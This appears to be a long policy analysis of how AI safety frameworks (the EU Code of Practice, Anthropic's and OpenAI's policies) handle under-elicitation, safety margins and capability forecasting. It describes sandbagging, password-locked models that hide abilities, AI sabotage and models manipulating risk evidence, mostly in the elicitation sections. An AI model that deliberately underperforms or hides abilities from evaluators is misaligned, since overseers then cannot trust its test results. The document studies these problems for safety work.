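The Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed all of it. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

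The safety chapter has a two-part rule on under-elicitation. Appendix 3.2 sets a minimum for elicitation. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that a model underperforms, whether by accident or on purpose. They must elicit as much from the model as the relevant misusers could, and test it with the tools it will probably have when people use it.

The other part is the safety margin that signatories apply under Measure 4.1 of the Code of Practice when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that fail or that someone bypasses. On assessment errors, the Code mentions under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments.

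The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin. It has to be "appropriate", and the signatory has to describe it in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. One signatory could use a best estimate and release a model while another used a cautious bound and held the same model back, and both could call their margins appropriate. The Code's mention of historical accuracy suggests a better method, though the Code doesn't require it. A developer could compare each model's scores before release with what users later got out of it, and set the margin from those gaps.

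Elsewhere the Code does contain numbers, such as the minimum of 20 business days that evaluators should have for most risks and methods. Signatories also have to arrange independent outside evaluations. If an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, they can proceed without one. Under Appendix 3.5, they must then account for the potential extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a default for missing evidence, but it doesn't specify how much to adjust, so a signatory could probably satisfy it with a very small adjustment.

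The recitals, which set out the principles behind the commitments, are stricter in tone. In recital (a), signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless they can "conclusively" rule out the risk with simpler ones, which is among the most demanding rebuttal standards. In recital (g), they recognise the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, but the only stated consequence is that they should extrapolate current trends when identifying risks. Missing evidence does not oblige anyone to restrict a model, so this version of the principle is much weaker than the one Sunstein criticised.

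OpenAI also assumes that its tests miss something. Its evaluations are meant to approximate everything the assumed adversary could extract, so its testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because elicitation techniques keep improving. But if the automated scores stay below preset levels, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. That is consistent with treating the result as a lower bound only if the preset levels are low enough to leave room for better elicitation, and the framework gives no figure for how much room they leave.

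OpenAI's approach to sandbagging is more definite. Its testers should find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or, failing that, use a conservative upper bound on the model's performance without sandbagging. The framework lists this as a potential response, so it is more a plan than a fixed rule.

The closest thing to a rule on unresolved capabilities is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that they did, even without direct evidence. It describes this as an example of a safety margin, applied out of "an abundance of caution". The passage describes past decisions and doesn't commit the company to doing the same in future.

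OpenAI adds that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a good score on them does not establish that the model has it. If a test measures a basic skill that the dangerous task requires, a model that fails it can't do the task, but a model that passes may lack other necessary skills. Barnett and Thiergart found successes more informative than failures, but they probably have different tests in mind. Their point applies to realistic simulations of the whole task. A rebuttal standard should therefore specify which kind of test it accepts.

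### Anthropic's move from numbers to arguments

Anthropic's policy used to contain the kind of numbers the Code leaves out. The 2023 version called for using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and the next threshold. Anthropic removed both figures in October 2024, explaining that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluations was too immature to support a confident choice of buffer. It had also found that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve their tests.

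| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about thresholds | Tests specified in advance | An affirmative case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Anthropic's analysis in a Risk Report |
| Timing | Every three months | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements | Every three to six months, plus extra analyses for significantly more capable models |
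| Elicitation | 1% of compute | Enough to match the expected efforts of adversaries | No level stated |
| Buffer | Sixfold | Informal estimates of future gains | No size stated |

Anthropic had reasonable grounds for dropping the numbers, since tests fixed in advance can miss new risks and can trigger restrictions on harmless models. But when nobody knows the right buffer, publishing a number lets outsiders see what the company assumed and argue for a different one, which is harder to do with an informal estimate. The EPA faced the same problem with low doses and chose a stated default.

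Until 2026, Anthropic's policy had AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards that a model needs once it crosses a threshold. The version in force in 2025 tied specific requirements to future thresholds. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 because it had concluded that lists of controls for future models were too rigid. The policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For example, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

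This puts the burden of persuasion on the developer, as a strict default would. For sabotage by an AI system, the burden applies once such sabotage is plausible. Anthropic expects early arguments to be fairly simple and to rest on what the system cannot do. As models improve, developers would need evidence from monitoring, internal controls and tests of the model's behaviour. If AI systems eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic thinks the analysis should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

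Anthropic does not define "strong" and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment. It would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. More importantly, these standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It argues that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue. Its own plans are narrower and include maintaining its existing protections against weapons misuse and publishing Risk Reports.

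A Risk Report covers Anthropic's public models and some internal ones. It must describe the threats considered, the evidence on each model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether Anthropic thinks it has crossed a threshold and why the benefits justify the risks. The company promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. The required contents don't separately list assumptions that fill gaps in the evidence, although such assumptions could fit under "additional relevant factors".

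Employees draft the report and others criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the policy, must also approve the report.

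Outside review is required in fewer cases. A report needs it when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days.

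The policy also contains a less obvious default about competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a model that can automate AI research until it has a strong argument for safety, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Missing information about competitors therefore releases Anthropic from the promise, just as evidence that they are close behind would. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell how close competitors are, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

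OpenAI may be moving in a similar direction. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Under such a rule, training would stop unless the developer produced the documentation. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a long-term aim and its current proposals as initial guidelines.

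### When one model's results can stand for another's

Under Appendix 2 of the Code of Practice, a signatory can skip some work, such as arranging outside evaluations, on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify as a safe reference, the earlier model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have been through the full process, with a finding of acceptable risk and a report to the AI Office. The signatory must also know enough about that model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

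The signatory then compares the new model with the reference, one risk at a time. The new model has to meet three conditions:

1. After looking for risks, the signatory does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible error or small gains that add no material risk.
3. The signatory knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

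The signatory has to add a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

This is stricter than the continuity rule described earlier. Results carry over only to a model that is about as capable or less capable, however small the increase in training computation. A signatory that wants to release a clearly stronger model has to assess it in full.

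The comparison depends on good benchmarks. If a test is so easy that the reference model scores 98%, a much stronger model might also score 98% and appear equally capable. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, but this helps only if harder ones exist. The Code is also lenient about older models, since a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment. If a reference model later proves unsafe, the signatory has six months to find another or to assess the newer model properly.

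If a model was below OpenAI's High threshold, a version that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or compresses from it ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. (Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.) This presumption is plausible for compression, which mainly makes a model cheaper to run. It is weaker for fine-tuning, because OpenAI also uses fine-tuning to draw out a model's abilities in tests when it plans to release the weights. If fine-tuning can reveal abilities that the first test missed, a fine-tuned version might cross a threshold that the original did not. The presumption would be safer if it applied only where testers had already fine-tuned the original for the dangerous task.

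Anthropic's current policy requires an extra analysis when the company releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a measure comparable to the earlier fourfold rise in effective compute.

### Which attackers to prepare for

The Code of Practice fully specifies one adversary. Signatories have to protect their models against theft by groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These attackers already have substantial infrastructure for cyberattacks but no prior access to the company. Signatories also have to defend against insiders and any other attackers they expect.

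There is no equivalent for people who misuse a model through the developer's own service. Signatories have to elicit as skillfully as the misusers in their scenarios, but they write those scenarios themselves. A signatory that imagines only amateurs can do less elicitation than one that imagines a professional team. OpenAI similarly adjusts its testing to the adversary in its threat model and that adversary's likely access, while Anthropic's policy defines attackers separately for each kind of weapon.

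The Code also waives the security requirements for any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. This rule applies the previous section's argument about rivals, though a general comparison of capabilities could overlook a specialised skill that the downloadable model lacks.

### Capabilities with no threshold

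A policy can also set a default by omission, as chemical assessments did when they left out inadequately studied substances. If a company's policy has no threshold for a capability, no test result for that capability can trigger safeguards under it.

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that testers can measure it. Other capabilities go into a research category, where OpenAI develops tests and threat models but usually has no threshold that would require safeguards. Measurability is a sensible condition for testing a capability, but an odd one for deciding whether to worry about it, because dangerous capabilities that are hard to measure are the kind that need a default.

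Such choices can depend heavily on definitions. The first version of OpenAI's framework had thresholds for persuasion, which OpenAI removed in 2025. It said persuasion called for a society-wide response and did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi agreed that society has to respond but thought OpenAI should still track the risk.

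The Code brought back the subject of harmful manipulation, naming it as one of four risks that every signatory has to consider and requiring measurable risk tiers for each. OpenAI's summary of its compliance has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it describes the company's approach as exploratory. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true, but monitoring finds the capability only once people are using it.

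Anthropic's table of thresholds covers weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks by human users. The threshold for automated research includes fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, reasoning that it probably suits current models best and is easier to assess. The implied default is that a model unable to automate AI research can't automate the other fields either. That could be wrong for a model with specialised tools or training data.

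### Promises and practice

These documents are good evidence of what companies and regulators have promised to assume, but not of what assessors do under deadline pressure. Anthropic plans to have a third party check roughly once a year whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were sound. Similarly, the December 2025 scoring of company frameworks gives credit for disclosing assumptions, so a company could score highly on that criterion by clearly stating a bad one.

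Writing a default into a law or policy does not show that the default is right. A signatory that adds ten points for under-elicitation may follow the Code faithfully and still add too few. To find out whether the adjustment is large enough, researchers have to measure how much more already-tested models can do with better elicitation.

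## Controlled experiments: how much do tests understate capability

Researchers measure how much tests understate capability in two ways. Some hide a known ability in a model and see how much of it they can recover. This reveals the full shortfall, but only in a model altered for the experiment. Others retest an ordinary model with better tools, more attempts or more computation. This shows only how much the earlier test missed compared with the later one, and an even better test might find more.

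### Why a score is a lower bound

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if its successes are genuine, since the model may have memorised a published solution or guessed luckily. Even a genuine score may be too low for any of these reasons:

| Source of shortfall | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The instructions don't lead the model to plan or to check its work |
| Tools | The model's browser cannot display a page that it needs |
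| Number of attempts | The model gets one try at a task it would solve on the third |
| Computation per attempt | The run hits a preset limit while the model is still making progress |
| Fine-tuning | Nobody has trained the model to follow instructions through a long task |
| Refusals | The model declines a harmful request, though a little fine-tuning would change that |
| Software faults | The test program cuts off part of the instructions |

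METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, published guidelines for handling such failures (METR, 2024). It calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, as with refusals and software faults. METR advises testers to fix these and rerun the task, or to count the task as a success. Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. METR advises testers to try to correct those on a separate set of practice tasks, but to count them as failures if they recur in the final test. METR called its guidelines informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

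### Recovering a hidden ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, each model imitated a much weaker one. The researchers then tried to restore the ability without the password, and used each model's score with the password to measure how much they had recovered. The main tasks were writing code, solving competition maths problems, explaining faults in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

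Where the model had to write a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good worked example often restored most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Examples from one subject usually restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no worked examples, only a way to recognise good answers. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining faults. It did worse on maths, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that was so bad at maths that there were few correct answers to learn from.

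The models had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's. The researchers had also installed the lock by fine-tuning, which may make it easy to remove. To check this, they trained tiny models from scratch with the lock in place. Unlocking those took two to four times as many examples, which was still a small number. A naturally hidden ability might be harder to find because the context that triggers it could be more complicated than a password. The experiment also doesn't show how much prompting alone can recover, since the researchers made no special effort to lock the models against clever prompts.

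### When elicitation is enough

In discussing human misuse, Barnett and Thiergart argue that outsiders probably can't draw out a capability if better-equipped testers can't. This argument is easy to apply to a lone attacker, but a team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill.

That reasoning assumes conditions stay the same. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can work on the model for years, using techniques that don't exist yet, which no test team can match. A developer that keeps the weights private can repeat its tests as techniques improve and respond if the scores rise.

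A larger team doesn't solve the problem if the model itself is underperforming, for instance because it learned to imitate people who are bad at the task. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks should correct this if three conditions hold:

1. The model underperforms on the training tasks in the same way as on the test tasks.
2. Underperforming costs the model something in training.
3. The training is extensive enough to change the behaviour.

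The password experiments illustrate how each condition can fail. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on a subject they had not locked, they recovered little of its performance in the locked subjects. A developer who has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five and tests on the other five could have the same problem if the model underperforms on just one of the test tasks. Training and testing on nearly identical tasks would avoid this, but the training might then teach the model a skill it didn't have.

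The second condition fails when the worked examples are worse than what the model could do. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their locked models on answers from a weaker model, many of which were wrong. The locked models ended up better than the weaker model but often far below their true ability, however many examples they saw. The researchers noted that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakened the conclusions one could draw from that test.

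This limitation matters more as models overtake the people who write the examples. In May 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in geometry. Nobody could have written that proof beforehand for the model to imitate. A model may also work best in ways that people don't, such as making many quick attempts, and imitating an expert could then make it perform worse. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems if testers can recognise good answers. But if the model rarely finds a good answer to learn from, reinforcement learning can fail the third condition, as it did in maths.

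Testers cannot yet detect sandbagging reliably, so a low score after fine-tuning is weaker evidence when a model might be underperforming on purpose.

### Ten attempts instead of one

Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time. A developer that reports only the 30% success rate therefore understates how likely an attacker with ten tries is to succeed.

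Real repeated attempts raise the score by less than this, because the same gap in a model's knowledge can make every attempt fail. An average score of 30% can also hide differences between tasks. If a model always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the others, extra attempts don't raise its score. If it solves half the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the rest, ten attempts raise its score to about 50%.

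In a note on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) quotes figures showing that AlphaCode, an early code-writing system, solved over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. If every problem had been equally hard and every try independent, a success rate of 15% with 1,000 tries would have risen to nearly 100% with a million.

Extra attempts are also useful only if the user can tell which one worked. A hacker finds out at once whether a break-in succeeded, but someone following a model's advice on a pathogen might need weeks of laboratory work to check each answer. The allowance for repeated attempts should therefore be larger for cyberattacks than for biology.

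Testers also have to decide whether to spend a fixed amount of computation on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, one long attempt solved 42% of the problems on average, while ten shorter attempts using the same total computation solved 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems, splitting the computation raised the score only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, so testers who add only short attempts may increasingly miss what a model can do in a long one.

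### Better tools and more computation

Early estimates of the shortfall in ordinary models focused on technique. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published improvements, such as better prompts, tools and ways of choosing among several answers, and estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy would have covered a fivefold gain but not a twentyfold one. However, researchers are more likely to publish techniques that work, so the survey may exaggerate how much a typical technique helps.

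In a separate experiment, METR (2024) measured how much OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 as an agent. On 195 tasks, the success rate rose from 5% for the base model to 30% for the June 2023 version. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that a competently fine-tuned agent is hard to improve dramatically. But it had only limited access to GPT-4 and expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

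More computation would not have helped those agents, whose scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. A token is a word or part of a word, and the number of tokens a run uses is a rough measure of its computation. More recent models can benefit from much larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, dates the change to about November 2025. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens on each cyber task. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond them.

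McFadyen and colleagues then ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity. They compared scores at the largest budget testers typically use with scores at a larger budget.

| Tasks | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
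| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains vary partly because the starting token budgets differ. Testers already run the two sets of software tasks with millions of tokens, so there was less left to gain. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that scores on the same two sets rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, hardly moved even with over 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

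Models also gained more from extra attempts when they received feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit more answers raised its score by 9 points without feedback on whether they were right, and by 25 points with it. Attackers on a computer network get that kind of feedback from the network itself. On AISI's cyber tasks, where the testers told models when they had succeeded, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

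AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why a token limit can hide the most serious abilities. The number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time the task would take a skilled person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

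AISI also estimates the length of cyber task at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget clearly helps, but the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. In a separate analysis, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with the smaller budget, so those tasks are too easy to show how much such models gain from more computation.

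Other results suggest that larger budgets do not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely improved performance on cyber tasks. This is weak evidence against AISI's findings, because it covers only one doubling, while going from 2.5 million to 50 million takes more than four, and because AISI tested different models. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents' scores on hacking problems rose with spending, but more expensive runs did not necessarily do better on a test of investigating security incidents.

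*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines agents tasked with improving other models. On easier tasks, extra tokens helped, mostly in the first half of the run. On harder tasks, the agents kept refining their initial strategy when they needed a different one, which a fresh attempt might find. METR researchers saw something similar on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, joelbkr recalls that they expected scores to level off as they added attempts, as single runs on those tasks usually do, but the scores kept rising.

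Even where scores keep rising, each further gain takes more tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracks four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems improved throughout, but eventually each tenfold increase in tokens added no more than the one before, and often less. Beyond some point, starting again was a better use of tokens than continuing.

Tests with large token budgets are still cheap compared with the decisions they inform. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At the average price, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,600, compared with $20 million for the safeguards in the earlier example.

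### How to write the under-elicitation rule

The simplest version adds a fixed margin to every score. It is easy to apply and hard to manipulate once the results are in, but no single margin fits the evidence. A margin of 12 points would be about right for the typical budget on FrontierMath but about 40 times too large on SWE-Bench Pro. A fixed margin also gives developers a reason to test badly. With a 12-point margin, a developer who runs a weak test and measures 40% ends up at 52%, while one who tests the same model thoroughly and measures 55% ends up at 67%.

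A margin that shrinks with documented effort corrects that incentive. A developer might have to add 20 points to its test score after basic prompting, 10 after fine-tuning and testing with large budgets, and 3 after an outside team has tried and failed to do better. Effort is hard to define, because a developer could record thousands of hours of work that had little chance of raising the score. An outside team's failure is better evidence than a log of hours if the team has equal access to the model and a reason to succeed.

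A required minimum effort specifies what testers must do before their score counts. Appendix 3.2 of the EU's Code of Practice sets such a requirement without giving amounts. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the method in more detail, with a checklist that includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping test tasks out of the training data, fixing glaring failures, trying the prompting techniques that might help and reporting negative results. AISI also considers what different attackers could manage, given their skill and computing resources. But good procedure does not determine how much effort is enough, and any fixed amount goes out of date. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would have been generous for the GPT-4 agents of 2024 but was too low for the best models two years later. Setting the minimum in dollars would help, because the number of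 tokens would then rise as prices fell.

A combination would work better than any of these alone. Testers would first match the spending, tools and fine-tuning available to the assumed adversary, and correct every spurious failure. If they couldn't match the adversary's full budget, they would extrapolate the scores to it. For example, if a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 52% at 50 million, and the adversary could use 500 million, they would add another 12 points for the next tenfold increase and use 64%. That estimate should usually be slightly high, and therefore cautious, because most curves flatten as budgets grow.

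Extending the curve fails when a model has solved almost nothing. No attempt at AISI's simulated network attack had succeeded before anyone tried 30 million tokens, so extending the curve would have justified no margin. Giving credit for each of the attack's 32 steps would make progress visible sooner. Where testers cannot give partial credit, the rule needs a fixed margin based on past cases.

That margin could come from comparing a model's scores before release with what users later achieved with it, as described earlier. METR's guidelines recommend running a similar check and having another team try to improve on the result. With 20 such comparisons, the largest gap would roughly estimate the 95th percentile. Estimating the 98th percentile, which the earlier example called for, would take about 50. Until that many exist, whoever sets the margin has to rely on judgement and should say so.

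The choice of unit also matters, because a model that already scores 95% cannot gain 10 points. One alternative unit is training computation. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much inference computation to reach the same score. At that rate, testing with 2.5 million tokens when an attacker could use 50 million is like testing a model trained with about one-eighth of the computation. This conversion is approximate because MIRI found that the ratio varies between tasks.

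Companies don't publish enough for outsiders to calculate any of these margins. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers disclosed about elicitation for their 2025 models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their methods, but the institute found no description from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Those five may have done such work without reporting it. Meta has since published a safety report, which McFadyen and colleagues cite as evidence that cyber performance improves with more computation.

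Even the detailed disclosures are hard to compare. OpenAI reported results from 12 attempts on some hacking challenges, while Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its cyber tests. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt would solve it at least once 72% of the time with 12 attempts and over 99% of the time with 50.

### What should displace the rule

A developer could argue that its scores have stopped rising. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra computation still lets a model solve new tasks. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve nearly flat if its slope over the last doubling of the budget is below 1 point per tenfold increase in budget. They use this threshold only to describe their results, and it would be a fragile legal standard. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, a curve with one new success during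 the last doubling would be nearly flat, but a second success would make it count as still rising.

A flat curve may also mean either that the model has reached its limit or that it is stuck in a poor strategy. A developer should therefore have to show that scores level off both in long runs and over many separate attempts. It should also have to fine-tune the model on examples at least as good as the performance the developer wants to rule out, and let an outside reviewer check the failed runs for spurious causes of failure. If nobody can supply such examples, or recognise a good answer, the margin should stay.

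The rebuttal should expire when a new model is released, since newer models tend to gain more from large token budgets. AISI found that, across models released over the past year, the length of cyber tasks they could complete grew about 60% faster when it tested them with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A margin based on older models could therefore be too small for newer ones.

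## Trend data: can results for one model stand for the next

Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for a full round of capability tests and the decision that followed. A developer that releases a new version every few months would rather not repeat this each time. The continuity rule would let it skip or shorten the tests for a model close enough to one it has already tested. The developer could also train a stronger model and rely on precursor capabilities for early warning.

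Anthropic used both shortcuts in 2025. It required no further testing of a model that was not "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. It also considered a model safely below both of its thresholds for automated AI research if the model could not do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours.

Early warnings are the riskier shortcut because the developer relies on them while the model is getting stronger. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might go from having few of the precursor skills to all of them with a small increase in scale. How likely such a jump is depends partly on what testers measure.

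### Loss, benchmark scores and long tasks

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It falls so smoothly with scale that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computation, according to its 2023 technical report. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

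Anthropic's chief science officer uses loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next, which teaches the model to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

Benchmark scores reflect both stages, so two models with the same loss can have very different scores. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post. The capability index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

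| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A continuity rule based only on loss would have allowed GPT-4o's test results to stand for o3's, although o3 scores 22 points higher. Loss also doesn't predict the order of the four OpenAI models' scores, since GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3.

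Success on long tasks can change faster still. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and the steps succeed independently. As the success rate per step rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the chance of finishing the task rises from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. Someone who counts only finished tasks will see little change and then a jump, although the success rate per step rose by the same amount each time.

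### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden jumps in ability a few years ago. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic problems on which scores stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then rose sharply.

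Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. On arithmetic problems, a model got no credit unless every digit was right. When they instead counted how many digits were wrong, the same models improved smoothly with size. In a large collection of benchmarks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

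Forecasters can use partial-credit scores to look for gradual progress beneath a sudden jump in all-or-nothing scores. But the all-or-nothing score is often the one that measures the danger, because an attacker gains nothing from an exploit that almost works. Partial credit is also useful only if testers know the steps in advance and the model follows them.

Later work on predicting benchmark scores has had mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-4 report also describes successfully forecasting the model's pass rate on a set of coding problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, but it says that some abilities remained hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. It also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter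 the trend.

Forecasts of an average over many benchmarks do better. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted a linear regression to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Release date and perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss, alone accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch index. This strongly supports continuity in general ability. However, an average can move steadily while one of the skills it covers jumps, and capability thresholds usually concern particular skills.

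### What a fourfold step could do

Suppose a model completes a proxy task in 5% of its attempts, and its successor uses four times the training computation. Forecasters often work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because log-odds can keep rising in a straight line while the success rate stays below 100%. A 5% success rate is log-odds of −2.94. If log-odds rise in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, a fourfold increase in computation adds about 0.6 times as much to them as a tenfold increase would, because log₁₀(4) is about 0.6.

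| Log-odds added by each tenfold increase | Log-odds after a fourfold increase | Success rate | Increase that would bring success to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.74 | 15% | About 30-fold |
| 5 | 0.07 | 52% | About 3.9-fold |

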